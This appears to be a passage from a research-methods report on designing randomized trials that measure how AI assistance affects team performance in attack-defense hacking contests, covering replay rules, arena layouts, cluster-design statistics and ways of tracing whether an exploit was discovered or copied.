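If AI help makes recorded attacks easy to adapt, blocking only exact replay can make the flag count a worse measure of discovery. In the earlier trial, AI help raised the share of teams that discover an exploit from 20 to 50 percent, and each team that did not had a 60 percent chance of copying one. Suppose the organizers add a random number to each connection to block exact replay. Unassisted teams can rarely adapt a recorded attack in time, so their chance of copying falls to 10 percent. Assisted teams' chance falls only to 50 percent because the AI system writes the necessary changes.

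| Rule | Assisted success | Unassisted success | Observed difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact replay works | 80% | 68% | 12 points |
| Exact replay fails | 75% | 28% | 47 points |

The gain in discovery is 30 points in both cases. With less copying overall, the error has changed from an understatement of 18 points to an overstatement of 17. These probabilities are invented. A designer should test a rule like this on both groups before relying on it, for example by giving assisted and unassisted people the same recorded attack and counting how many can adapt it.

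### Services that differ between teams

If every team's service has a different flaw, the attacks a team receives won't work against other teams. Of the rules considered here, only this one could stop teams from reusing what they learn about a bug while still letting defenders see the traffic. Putting the same flaw in a different place for each team offers less protection, since a team that understands the flaw can look for it in other teams' services.

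However, identical services also let a team find a flaw in its own copy and use it on every other team. Suppose ten teams play, five with one version of a service and five with another. A team that finds a flaw in its own version can attack four opponents instead of nine. A copier has the same four possible targets, so using two versions makes discovery less rewarding as well as copying. To attack the other five teams, a team would need a copy of their version. In the Cyber Grand Challenge, machines could similarly download the repaired programs that rivals had submitted and tailor an attack to each.

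Some flaws will also probably be harder to find than others. If the assisted teams get the easier versions, the difference will look like an effect of AI. The organizers can assign versions randomly within each group, and should have testers from outside the trial try every version first. Software that inserts flaws automatically could reduce the work of producing versions, but the organizers would still have to check that people find the versions about equally difficult.

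A less ambitious variation keeps the flaw and changes only secrets such as passwords and account names. At DEF CON in 2020, many services ran as 256 separate copies for 16 teams, so that each attacker had a private copy of each victim's service. The organizers did this partly to stop one team's attack from disrupting another's. Organizers could also give each copy its own secrets. A recorded request that contained them would then fail on other copies until the copier replaced them. This blocks unchanged replay and adds almost no work for defenders, but it does not stop a team that understands the bug.

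Private copies give organizers more to get wrong. The Order of the Overflow's *DC 28 CTF Postmortem* describes problems with a service called bdooos in 2020, though it does not list stealth ports among that year's problems. A faulty update switched the service from shared copies to private ones, and new flags ended up in the wrong place. Teams with working exploits captured expired flags and earned nothing. The service also published a team's flag to everyone when that team failed an availability check, so rivals could score without an exploit. In a trial, organizers should keep running their own exploit against every copy to check that it returns the current flag.

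### Choosing rules for a trial

Trial designers may want to borrow the rules of the best-known contest, DEF CON's, which has changed organizers again. DEF CON announced a group called the Benevolent Bureau of Birds as the organizers for 2026, and UBC (2026), the Canadian university where some of them are based, reports that they have a fixed four-year term. The final that August was still an attack-defense game. Georgia Tech describes about seven hours of play on each of the first two days and two and a half on the third, with teams free to keep working overnight.

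Teams clearly had access to recorded traffic in 2026, because the new rule for winning back points depended on it. Georgia Tech does not mention a delay or any way to hide attacks. The new rule restores some of the traffic monitoring that the Order of the Overflow wanted to revive in 2020, but it also leads teams to their rivals' exploits, so a trial that tests discovery should leave it out.

The table matches rules to the abilities a researcher might want to measure, since no set of rules suits every trial. Researchers can also separate teams completely, so that no team receives another's attacks.

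| Aim of the trial | Access to captures | Other rules | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own discovery | None until the game ends | Organizers host the services, launch the exploits and keep patches private | Defenders cannot learn from attacks |
| Building an exploit for a known flaw | None | Organizers describe the flaw and test exploits on an unpatched copy | Does not measure finding |
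| Copying | The same recordings for every team at the same moment | Fresh targets, with exploits that range from easy to hard to adapt | Does not show how often attackers capture exploits outside the game |
| Defense based on traffic | Immediate | A different flaw in each team's service | Versions may differ in difficulty |
| Discovery and live defense in one game | After a fixed delay announced beforehand | One session without an overnight break | Copying is possible once the delay is over |
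| Overall performance | As in the contest or workplace that the trial imitates | Identical services and the usual scoring | The score mixes discovery with copying |

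## Placing teams in arenas and trial arms

Completely separating teams prevents copying but removes the live opponents for which evaluators chose attack-defense games. A designer has to decide which teams can attack one another and whether to randomly assign the AI system to individual teams or whole arenas. Both decisions affect what the trial estimates, even if the teams' abilities stay the same.

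Whatever the layout, the trial should randomize whole teams rather than individuals. Teammates share what they find, so an unassisted member would benefit from an assisted one. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists splitting teams among its threats to validity, and adds that analyzing such teammates as if they were independent makes the results look more precise than they are.

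### Mixed arenas

The simplest layout is an ordinary contest in which some teams have the AI system and some don't. Conditions in an arena, such as a network failure or an unusually hard service, affect both groups, so their effects largely cancel out when the groups are compared.

A mixed arena estimates the advantage of having AI when a given share of the opponents also have it. In the ten-team example, that advantage was 13 points with one assisted team and 6 points with nine. A researcher who uses this layout should therefore report the assisted share with the result, as in "AI raised success by 9 points when half the teams had it".

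If the organizers withhold traffic captures and no exploit reaches another team in any other way, the same layout can measure discovery. In the example, 50 percent of assisted teams and 20 percent of unassisted teams would then succeed, so the measured gain would equal the true gain of 30 points. The organizers would still have to test exploits on an unpatched copy of each service.

### Whole arenas in one arm

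The lottery can instead give the AI system to every team in an arena or to none. Unassisted teams then never meet an assisted opponent, and the trial estimates the effect of giving everyone in a game AI. In the example, the difference was 34 points with one step of copying and 13 points when copied exploits could spread further.

Putting assisted and unassisted teams in separate arenas keeps exploits found with AI away from the unassisted teams, but assisted teams still copy from one another and have more exploits to copy. They also face opponents who may be better at patching. If AI helps defenders more than attackers, teams in assisted arenas could steal fewer flags even though every team has become more skilled.

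### Teams on their own

In the third layout, each team gets a private set of targets and has no contact with the others. Researchers at the Austrian Institute of Technology used this layout for StealthCup, a contest to find out which attacks security monitoring misses. *StealthCup* (Kern, Steffan and colleagues, 2025) describes how 12 teams with 52 members attacked identical copies of a company network joined to a simulated industrial plant. Each team had 13 servers to itself. The organizers assumed that no traffic, passwords or changes to the machines would pass from one team's copy to another's.

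Eight teams completed the easier objective, creating an administrator account on the office network. Only one of them also completed the harder objective, causing a simulated chemical spill. Teams received penalty points for every alert they set off, and the lowest total won. A trial could use this kind of score because it still distinguishes between teams that have reached the same objective.

Two practices from StealthCup, which was not a trial of AI, would cause trouble in one. All participants could see every alert on a live dashboard, so teams learned a little about how their rivals were doing. Late in the event, the organizers gave passwords for the plant to selected participants with more industrial experience. That was a reasonable way to get more data on attacks against the plant, but in a trial, the effect of giving selected teams a hint could easily be mistaken for an effect of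 AI.

With fixed targets, this layout estimates what AI adds when nobody reacts. To also test defense, the organizers can run scripted opponents that send every team the same attacks at the same times. Every team then has the same chances to patch flaws and copy exploits, regardless of which rivals have AI. A script can't adapt, however, and players may work out its pattern. An AI agent could adapt, but each team would need to face a separate instance with no memory of the other games. Human opponents are riskier because someone who attacks several teams may use a trick learned from one against the next.

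### Varying the share of assisted teams

A single mixed arena can't show how much the unassisted teams gained from their rivals' AI, because every team in it is exposed to the AI's effects. Hudgens and Halloran worked out in 2008 how to measure such effects when interference stays within groups, which statisticians call partial interference. Their design randomly assigns each group a share of members to treat, then randomly picks which members get the treatment. In an attack-defense trial, the groups are arenas, and the share of teams given AI might be 0, 50 or 100 percent.

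*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) summarizes the four effects they defined. The direct effect is the result of changing one participant's treatment while everyone else's stays the same. The indirect effect is the result of changing the treatment of others in the group while the participant's own stays the same. The total effect combines the two. The overall effect compares a group's average outcome with that of a group in which nobody is treated. The table shows all four for the ten-team example with one step of copying.

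| Effect | Comparison | Difference (before rounding) |
|---|---|---:|
| Direct, at 50% | Assisted and unassisted teams in half-assisted arenas | 9 points |
| Indirect, on unassisted teams | Unassisted teams in half-assisted and in unassisted arenas | 18 points |
| Total, at 50% | Assisted teams in half-assisted arenas and teams in unassisted arenas | 27 points |
| Overall, at 50% | All teams in half-assisted arenas and teams in unassisted arenas | 22 points |
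| Overall, at 100% | Teams in fully assisted and in unassisted arenas | 34 points |

(The "total treatment effect" that Spang and colleagues define corresponds to the overall effect at 100 percent, not to the total effect at 50 percent.)

In this example, having five assisted rivals raises an unassisted team's chance of success by 18 percentage points, twice the lead that assisted teams have over it in the same arena. Varying the share of assisted teams across arenas separates the effect of a team's own AI from the effect of its rivals' AI. It doesn't separate discovering exploits from copying them, because AI that only made people better at copying would also help their own team.

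The calculation also assumes that outcomes depend on the share of opponents who are assisted, not on which ones are. That is doubtful in a contest where one team may find most of the exploits. In *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference* (2017), Baird, Bohren and colleagues show that a weaker assumption is enough, namely that the share determines the average outcome, even if individual outcomes depend on who gets the treatment. The lottery within each arena then averages over strong and weak recipients. But with only a few arenas, the average could depend heavily on where the best teams were placed.

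Baird and colleagues also show that a trial can detect spillover only if it treats different shares of different groups, with at least one share strictly between 0 and 100 percent. This rules out trials that treat the same share of every group and trials that treat each group either fully or not at all.

Their paper calls the effects of a treatment "diversionary" when the treatment helps its recipients at the expense of others in the group. Under zero-sum scoring, as in the 2013 and 2014 DEF CON finals, the effects of AI on points are diversionary by design.

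The best-known use of such a design shows how much data it needs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2012), Crépon, Duflo and colleagues studied a French program that helped young graduates find work. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent, then randomly offered help to that share of its eligible job seekers. After eight months, those offered help were 2.3 percentage points more likely to have a long fixed-term contract than job seekers in the same areas who were not.

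Part of that gap seems to have come from jobs that people without the offer lost out on. Job seekers without the offer did 1.3 points worse in areas with the program than in areas without it, but this estimate was not statistically significant. Crépon and colleagues also could not show that the harm changed with the share of job seekers treated, and they suggest that the trial may have lacked the power to do so. A hacking trial would probably have fewer than a tenth as many arenas as this trial had areas.

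### A two-by-two design

A researcher can assign whole arenas to four conditions to find out how much access to captures changes the measured effect of AI. Teams in half the arenas get the AI system. Within each half, teams in some arenas can read their captures during the game, and teams in the others can't. The table again uses the ten-team example.

| Captures | All teams assisted | No team assisted | Effect of AI |
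|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Released | 88% | 54% | 34 points |
| Withheld | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

Captures raise success by 38 points in the assisted arenas and by 34 in the unassisted ones, so copying matters in both. The 4-point difference between the two AI effects measures only how much more the assisted arenas gain from captures, not how much copying there is.

A positive difference can also arise even if AI doesn't make people better at copying. In this example, the assisted arenas gain more only because they contain more discoverers. If copied exploits can spread further, the AI effect with captures falls to 13 points and the difference becomes −17.

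Withholding captures also slows patching, and it may do so more when teams have AI. Suppose that in the assisted arenas with captures, defenders patch so fast that a quarter of the teams that would have stolen a flag find every opponent protected. Even though teams are as good at copying exploits as before, success in those arenas falls from 88 to 66 percent. The AI effect with captures falls from 34 to 12 points, and the difference between that effect and the one without captures goes from 4 to −18 points.

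Testing exploits on an unpatched copy would remove that problem, but teams without captures might still discover more exploits simply because they spend more time reading code. Without captures, defenders have to search their own services for flaws, and they can also use any flaw they find to attack other teams. A researcher should record how teams divide their time in all four conditions before attributing the whole difference to copying.

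The difference is also hard to estimate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* advises that testing whether an effect differs between conditions takes about four times the sample needed for the effect itself. The calculation compares four averages, each from a quarter of the arenas, which doubles the standard error, and halving it again takes four times the data. A difference half as large as the main effect would need 16 times as many arenas as the main effect does, and the 4 points in the example would need roughly 200 times as many.

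### The price of assigning whole arenas

Teams in the same arena tend to have similar results, because they face the same opponents and copy exploits from the same discoverers. A tenth team from one arena therefore adds less information than a team from another arena. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity as the share of the total variation in outcomes that lies between arenas. It ranges from 0, when teams in the same arena are no more alike than teams in different arenas, to 1, when all teams in an arena have the same result.

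When whole arenas go to one arm, the number of teams must rise by a factor called the design effect. With m teams per arena, it is

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With m = 10 and ρ = 0.2, this gives 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, so 200 teams in 20 arenas carry about as much information as 71 independent teams. A trial that needs 40 independent teams in each arm would need 112 teams per arm, which would take 12 arenas of ten. Researchers often overlook this clustering. In *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) say that treating learners from the same classroom as independent is a particularly frequent error in their field.

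Smaller arenas are cheaper. The table divides 200 teams in four ways, with ρ = 0.2 throughout.

| Arenas | Teams per arena | Design effect | Equivalent independent teams |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50 | 4 | 1.6 | 125 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.8 | 71 |
| 10 | 20 | 4.8 | 42 |
| 4 | 50 | 10.8 | 19 |

Putting more teams in an arena soon adds little information. With a within-arena correlation of ρ = 0.2, an arena of any size provides no more information than five independent teams. But a team with three opponents instead of nine has fewer targets and fewer chances to receive an exploit, so using smaller arenas may change the measured effect of AI as well as make the estimate more precise.

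Without a pilot, any value of ρ is a guess. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20, though they vary widely, so 0.2 would be high for a classroom. It may be too low for hacking contests, because teams in an arena can copy the exploit that decides the outcome from one another, whereas students in a class share a teacher.

In the ten-team example with one step of copying, ρ is about 0.24 in unassisted arenas and 0.10 in assisted ones. If exploits can spread further, ρ rises to about 0.75 in the unassisted arenas, because usually either nobody finds the flaw or nearly everyone gets the exploit. The design effect there is about 7.7, so 200 teams would provide only as much information as 26 independent ones.

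The formula doesn't apply to comparisons within mixed arenas, where the similarity between teams helps because whatever they share cancels out. For this reason, Hemming and Taljaard (2023), in *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial*, advise medical researchers to randomize whole groups only when necessary. They point out that making up for contamination, where the comparison group gets some of the treatment, often takes fewer extra participants than making up for the design effect.

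Their advice assumes that contamination predictably makes the treatment look weaker, but copying can also inflate the measured effect or create one where none exists. Copying can also increase the number of teams needed by more than assigning whole arenas to one arm does. In the earlier example where both groups copied equally well, copying raised that number about fivefold, compared with 2.8 times for whole arenas.

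Varying the assisted share requires the most teams. With ten arenas at 0 percent, ten at 50 percent and ρ = 0.2, the standard error of the 18-point spillover would be about 12 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, a researcher would need about 34 arenas at each of the two shares, or 680 teams in total. *Defining and Estimating Outcomes Directly Averted by a Vaccination Program* notes that researchers rarely run two-stage trials, and the number of teams required helps explain why.

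### Small trials

With very few arenas, even the most extreme result could be due to chance. Suppose a researcher assigns three of six arenas to AI, and all three do better than the other three. Two of the 20 ways to choose three arenas out of six would produce a split this extreme, one in each direction, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/20, or 0.10.

With eight arenas, there are 70 ways to choose four for one arm, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. Hemming and Taljaard therefore give eight groups as the minimum for the usual threshold of 0.05. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI, which requires at least 12 arenas. A two-by-two trial needs at least 16 arenas for either of its two AI effects to reach even 0.05 on its own.

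Meeting these minimums makes a result possible but not necessarily likely. Standard statistical models also tend to produce false positives when there are few groups. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* recommends reducing each group to a single summary, such as an arena's average, when there are very few groups.

A designer can learn more from a few arenas by having every team play a short game without AI beforehand. The designer can then use the results to form arenas of similar strength before the lottery and to adjust for remaining differences afterwards. Recruitment should also be complete before the lottery, because if teams can find out their arm before signing up, the strongest may decline to play without AI.

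Having each arena play twice, once with AI and once without, would make even better use of it. But people who have played with AI may remember techniques it showed them, and Hemming and Taljaard warn against such crossover designs when effects can carry over. Having every arena play without AI first would avoid this, but teams would then enter the second game with more practice as well as AI.

### Staggered starts

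Another option is to start every arena without AI and introduce it to the arenas at different times, in random order. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge design. It appeals to organizers as fair because every team eventually gets the AI system. However, it may require assumptions about how outcomes would have changed over time without the AI system, and about whether the system's effect is immediate and constant.

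Attack-defense games fit those assumptions poorly. By hour five, teams have found the easy flaws, patched many services and launched exploits. A team that gets AI at that point has less left to discover but more to copy than a team that gets it in hour one. If teams know when their AI will arrive, they may also put off difficult work until it does. And if a team finds a flaw in hour three, gets AI in hour four and first exploits the flaw in hour five, the researcher may credit the AI.

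Players talk about the services after a session, so teams in arenas that run on later days may already know about them. If organizers can't run all the arenas at once, they should prepare new services for each session and include both arms in each session, so that they don't mistake a difference between days for an effect of AI.

### Leaks between arenas

Players in different arenas can still share exploits even when their networks are separate. Friends on different teams may share a chat channel, a university club may enter several teams, and one person may help two teams. If someone posts an exploit in a channel that players in every arena can read, the 20 arenas act as one large arena, and the calculations above no longer hold.

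Even a small leak can noticeably reduce the measured gain from assistance. Suppose captures are withheld, but one in ten of the unassisted teams that would have failed receives an exploit from an assisted arena. Unassisted success then rises from 20 to 28 percent, and the measured gain falls from 30 to 22 points, assuming nothing leaks the other way.

Organizers can put all of a club's teams in the same arena, forbid anyone from playing for two teams, and keep technical detail off public scoreboards. If assisted teams share an AI account whose chat history or memory carries over, the AI system could give one team's exploit to another, even if the teams have never met. Using different account names in each arena's services also helps, because an attack that contains another arena's names almost certainly came from there.

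### Which layout to use

A trial of discovery or exploit building should keep teams apart and assign the AI system team by team. Doing so avoids the design effect, and 80 teams would give a good chance of detecting a gain as large as the example's 30 points. If the trial must include live defense, mixed arenas without captures are the next best choice. Isolated teams also suit a trial of copying if organizers send each team the same recorded attacks.

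When a trial measures overall performance, the layout depends on who will use the result. A security team deciding whether to adopt AI needs to know how it would do against current opponents, so mixed arenas should have a realistic share of assisted teams. If nearly all serious teams already use AI, that might mean nine assisted teams and one unassisted. A developer or government that wants to know what happens when everyone gets a model should compare fully assisted arenas with unassisted ones, using a measure that isn't zero-sum.

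Varying the share of assisted teams across arenas is worth the expense only when the trial's main purpose is to measure spread from assisted to unassisted teams and the researcher can recruit hundreds of teams. The two-by-two design is mainly useful to researchers who are planning a series of trials and need to know whether releasing traffic captures would change the results. If they have fewer than 16 arenas, they would do better to withhold captures in all of them and study copying in a separate test.

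## Tracing which team found an exploit first

Organizers who release traffic captures need a way to tell discovered exploits from copied ones after the game. Those who withhold captures need one too, in case something leaked. For each service, reviewers should label each team's first theft of a flag from any opponent as a discovery or a copy. With 20 teams and eight services, there are at most 160 such cases, few enough for people to examine every one.

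Each case gets one of three labels. "Found" means the team discovered the exploit itself, as defined earlier. "Copied" means the team used a rival's exploit to make its own, whether it sent the same bytes again or rewrote them. "Unknown" means the evidence supports neither label. If a team locates a flaw itself but needs a captured attack to exploit it, the case is labeled "copied". The trial can still use the team's sealed report to credit it for finding the flaw.

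### Records to keep

Most of the evidence has to be collected during the game, because players forget and files change.

| Record | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic of all teams, timed by one clock | Which exploits reached a team before its first success | Whether anyone on the team looked at them |
| Log of when each team opened each capture | That a team had not yet read an exploit | What a reader understood |
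| History of the exploit code | What the team's exploit could do at a given time | Where the idea came from |
| AI conversation logs | That a player gave the AI system captured traffic | What players described in their own words |
| Notes on how the team found the bug | That the team understood the flaw by a given time | Whether notes written later are accurate |

The organizers need to store what each team received as well as what crossed the network. Nunes, Shakarian and colleagues (2016) report in *Argumentation Models for Cyber Attribution* that DEF CON teams have received either a live feed without the senders' addresses or a full feed delayed by minutes to hours, depending on the year. If a feed is delayed by two hours, teams receive each packet two hours after its timestamp. Withholding captures, or logging when teams open them, works only if the organizers host the services.

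Players can change the dates in a code history, so their tools should send every saved version to the organizers automatically. A team that doesn't want to reveal its exploit during the game can send a cryptographic fingerprint of each version instead, and hand over the files afterwards. A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the fingerprint arrived, but it doesn't prove who wrote the file.

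Tang and colleagues logged every prompt and response by giving participants an assistant that ran through the researchers' own server. If the assistant is an agent, the log should also include the commands it ran and the files it opened, because an agent can read a traffic capture without anyone pasting it into a chat.

Even complete logs don't record every source of help. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, tested AI agents on 13 Android apps and searched the transcripts of successful runs, available for 114 of 124, for answers the agents had looked up. In four runs, an agent had fetched a public warning about a flaw, known since 2023, in the file-sharing program ownCloud. One agent then built a working exploit for it, which Zhang and colleagues count as building an exploit but not as a new discovery. Agents may also have learned of a flaw during training, which a transcript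 would not show. Organizers can largely avoid this problem by writing new services.

Notes are most useful when players write them as they work. Kern and colleagues required write-ups only for each StealthCup team's final run, so they could not analyze how techniques had changed over earlier attempts. They recommend mandatory, timestamped logs of every attacker action.

AI logs exist only for assisted teams, which creates a bias. If labellers can trace the origin of more exploits for those teams, the two groups will have different shares of exploits with unknown origin even if they copy equally often. Asking every team for a short note each half hour and saving everyone's command history would reduce this difference.

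### Exposure

Labellers first list every working exploit for the service that reached the team before its first success. If the list is empty and the traffic records are complete, they label the exploit "found" and need no further tests.

An exploit belongs on the list even if it failed against this team. A patched service can block an attack that works elsewhere, but the team still receives the traffic and can copy the exploit from it. Lost flags are therefore a poor guide to which exploits a team has seen. The organizers should replay the traffic each team received against an unpatched service to find the exploits that work.

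Replaying every payload, meaning the data an attacker sent over a connection, is feasible even for a large contest. DEF CON's 2013 final produced about a million distinct payloads. If each replay took one second, 50 machines could finish in about five and a half hours. Services that require a fresh random number in each conversation would need special handling.

Exposure begins when the team opens the traffic capture. If the log of openings is unreliable, it begins when the capture arrives. A capture also counts as opened when an AI agent or automatic traffic tool reads it. Public patches and failed attempts that would not work on any copy of the service do not count as exposure, but labellers should note them as possible hints.

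### Similarity and the DEF CON 21 study

If the team was exposed, labellers remove the parts of the exploits that any copier would have to change, such as addresses and account names, and then compare the team's exploit with every exploit on the list. A close match is evidence of copying, but the lack of one is only weak evidence against it, since a copier may have rewritten the attack.

A matching payload proves little by itself, as the largest study of shared attacks shows. In *Cyber-Deception and Attribution in Capture-the-Flag Exercises*, Nunes, Kulkarni and colleagues (2015) analyzed about 10 million recorded streams from the 2013 final at DEF CON 21, which had 20 teams. They fingerprinted each stream's contents and called a payload "deceptive" if several teams had sent it to the same target. Just under 35 percent of the distinct payloads were deceptive, but repeats of them by teams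 other than the first user made up almost 90 percent of all the attacks.

A payload can meet the definition without having been copied. Two teams could independently write the same short request, or one could have given it to the other. The study also doesn't describe any step that separates working exploits from failed attempts or harmless requests. The count misses some copies too. Changing one byte gives a payload a new fingerprint, so edited copies look like originals, and copied attacks aren't counted if a team uses them only on targets that the original attacker left alone. The true share of copied payloads could therefore be higher or lower than 35 percent.

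Nunes and colleagues then trained classifiers to identify which team launched an attack, using how often each byte value and processor instruction appeared in it. For each target, they trained on the first 90 percent of the attacks and tested on the rest. The best classifier was right 37 percent of the time, compared with 5.3 percent for guessing among the 19 possible attackers. Most of the errors occurred because more than one team had used the same payload.

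They also removed some of the shared samples from the training data. Keeping only the samples from each payload's earliest user lowered accuracy to 34 percent, while keeping those from its three most frequent users raised it to 42 percent. They chose three because it worked best, so the gain may be slightly overstated. The earliest user may still be a good guess for the discoverer, despite the lower accuracy, since the classifier had to predict who would send the payload late in the game, and by then that was often another team.

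In the 2016 paper, Nunes and colleagues reached 62 percent by adding rules about timing and who had used a payload before. One rule assumed that the first user of a shared payload was not the team now sending it. This assumption is sensible for their task, but a trial's organizers already know who sent most attacks and need to know where the sender got the exploit. Neither paper tests a method for that.

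### When teams use the same AI model

Similarity between exploits is weaker evidence of copying when teams use AI, because teams that ask the same model for an exploit may get nearly the same one. Software maintainers already see something like this with bug reports. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in 2026 of "different people finding the same things with the same tools" (Linux Pro Magazine, *AI Flooding the Linux Kernel Security Mailing List*). Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a lead developer of the network software HAProxy, as saying that duplicate reports now arrive daily, which never used to happen.

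Those reports show people converging on bugs, but some reporters may have heard of a bug from others. The five agents that Zhang and colleagues tested worked in isolation. Together they found 19 flaws. All five found the same four, and three flaws accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Each agent used a different model, so convergence on easy flaws does not require a shared model. But when the agents had no source code, three of them each found a flaw that the other four missed. A match on an obscure flaw is therefore better evidence of copying than a match on an obvious one.

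The code itself also converges. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming problems several times each. They scored the similarity of pairs of solutions from 0 to 1, based on wording, structure and data flow. In C++, pairs from the same model averaged 0.76 and pairs from different models 0.55. Using the same style of prompt raised similarity by only 0.02 to 0.03, so two teams could word their requests differently and still receive similar code.

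None of these solutions were exploits, and several of the models were old by 2026. But the pattern extends beyond code. *Artificial Hivemind*, a 2025 study of open-ended questions, found that repeated answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

When teams use AI assistants, similar surface details lose more of their value as evidence of copying than similar overall approaches do. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 programs submitted to Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. As AI assistants spread, the programs grew more alike in surface details such as variable names, but he found no such trend in their overall approach. By May 2026, 91.9 percent of the programs that set a random seed (an arbitrary starting number) used 42 at least once. Two exploits with the same variable names and arbitrary constants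 might once have looked like obvious copies, but now both teams may have accepted the model's defaults.

Burtch's other finding should reassure labellers less than it seems to, because Kaggle contestants can choose among many approaches that work, while the flaw in a service dictates much of an exploit. The best remaining clues to an exploit's origin are details specific to the rival team, such as an address on its network, a test message that a player typed, or a pointless step left over from debugging. A model working for another team would have no reason to produce them.

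A small calculation shows how much the evidence can weaken. Suppose that 80 percent of copied exploits match the original closely. Among exploits that people write independently, 2 percent match that closely by chance, but among those that the same model writes independently, 40 percent do. If copying and discovery were equally likely beforehand, a close match makes the probability of copying

0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.02) ≈ 98 percent without the model

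0.80 ÷ (0.80 + 0.40) ≈ 67 percent with it

### A baseline from isolated runs

The 40 percent is invented, but organizers can estimate the real figure. They run the trial's AI system many times on each service, with the same model version and tools that the teams have but without any traffic from the game or access to the internet. They keep every exploit that works and measure how close each one is to the rival's exploit that the team may have copied. If k of n isolated exploits are at least as close as the team's, then

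chance of so close a match without copying ≈ (k + 1) ÷ (n + 1)

The added ones count the team's exploit itself as one more attempt, so the estimate is never zero. If 14 of 40 isolated exploits are as close, the estimate is 15/41, or 37 percent, and the match means very little. If none are as close, the estimate is 1/41, or 2.4 percent.

Organizers need at least 100 isolated exploits for a service if they want to call a match suspicious only when fewer than 1 percent of independent discoveries would match as closely. The threshold has to be strict because there are so many cases. Even at 1 percent, about one or two of 160 independent discoveries would look like copies.

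Every model needs its own baseline because the average similarity between solutions from the same model ranged from 0.67 to 0.88 among the models that Nogueira and colleagues tested. A match that is unusual for one model could therefore be ordinary for another. The baseline should also use only isolated exploits for the same flaw, or ordinary matches will look suspicious.

Agents running alone may write different exploits than they would with a player steering them, so some of the runs should include testers from outside the trial who work as a team would. Unassisted teams also need a baseline, made entirely from exploits that people wrote without AI. Organizers will rarely find 100 of those, so they will seldom be able to use similarity to decide a case involving an unassisted team.

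### Whether both exploits use the same bug

Two exploits that use different flaws can look alike because the service requires the same login and menu choices. To check, the organizers prepare one version of the service for each known flaw, with only that flaw repaired, and run both exploits on every version. If both exploits fail on the same version and work on all the others, they use the same flaw.

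Zhang and colleagues used such a comparison to identify the flaw behind each exploit. In 120 of the 124 successful runs, the exploit behaved differently on the vulnerable version and the repaired one. One of the other four exploits reached the same result through two separate openings in a home-automation app, so closing either left the other available. Repairing both at once would have shown what the exploit depended on. According to *SoK* (2026), four automated systems in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, a contest in finding and repairing bugs, similarly grouped attack inputs by whether a single patch stopped them all.

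The patches have to be narrow. A patch that disables the whole refund page will stop every exploit that uses that page, making unrelated bugs look identical. Zhang and colleagues wrote most of their patches themselves, keeping them minimal, and checked that each patch removed its flaw and left the app working.

Labellers mark a team's exploit as "found" if it uses a different bug from every exploit the team had received, even if the team borrowed some routine steps from a rival. If the exploit shares a bug with one the team had received, the team may have copied the bug or found it independently, so labellers check the team's earlier work.

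### Earlier work

The organizers take the saved versions of the team's exploit and run them in order on an unpatched copy of the service. If a working version existed before exposure, the team found the exploit on its own. It doesn't matter how similar the rival's exploit was or when the team first used its own.

Other records can show that a team copied its exploit. For example, the first working version may contain a block of bytes from the capture, or a player may have asked the AI system to make a recorded attack work on another team. This direct evidence justifies the label "copied" even if the finished exploit looks original. Without it, labellers should use "copied" only if the exploit uses the same bug as the rival's and is more similar to it than the baseline can plausibly explain.

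It is harder to tell whether a team copied an exploit if it had already made partial progress when a rival's attack arrived. A team may have been examining the right function for an hour before the attack, then finished its exploit ten minutes after it. It might have finished anyway, or the attack might have supplied the missing step. If researchers can't tell which from the logs, they should label the case "unknown" and allow for it in the analysis.

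Two people should label each case independently, using rules fixed before the game. They will often learn from the logs whether a team had AI, so they should write down a provisional label after the bug test and before opening any logs. The researcher can then check whether reading the logs changed labels more often for one group of teams than the other.

### Markers in the traffic

Organizers could trace some copied exploits by putting a harmless, unique marker in each connection. Suppose a service starts each connection by sending a random session label, which the client is supposed to return, but the service works normally even if the returned label is wrong. When Team F attacks Team G, it receives a new label and returns it. If Team G then replays the recorded attack against a third team, the replay includes the old label. The organizers can look up that label and see that the service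 issued it to Team F.

Giving each connection its own label works better than giving each team's service a single label. If every visitor to Team G's service received the same label, an attacker might save it in a script and use it against every team, and the attacker's own attacks would look like copies of traffic Team G had recorded.

Flags already provide some of the information needed to trace an exploit. The 2014 organizers could tell which team's service a flag came from and in which round. But the victim's service sends the flag to the attacker, and the flag isn't part of the attack itself, so a team that copies the attack has no reason to resend it.

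Players also leave markers by accident, such as the port numbers to which their exploits send stolen flags, but two teams may choose the same port independently. Yam lists port 1337, hacker slang for "elite", for both routards and codered, and port 10101 for both team9447 and mslc. Either match could be due to copying or to a shared taste for memorable numbers, so organizers should generate markers at random.

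A marker from someone else's connection is strong evidence that an exploit was copied, but a copied exploit may not contain one. A team that edits the exploit may remove the marker, and an AI system that rewrites the attack as a clean script probably will. Researchers who rely on markers would then detect more copies by unassisted teams than by assisted ones, and if they treated unmarked exploits as discoveries, they would overstate how much AI helps teams discover exploits.

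The marker also must not break the exploits it labels. Adding bytes to an attack on its way to the target could break an exploit that depends on exact positions in memory, as ShellSwap's designers found when they replaced shellcode. A label that the service itself requests avoids this problem because attackers write their exploits to include it. The organizers should still test their own exploits with correct, outdated and missing labels before the game.

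### When the records mislead

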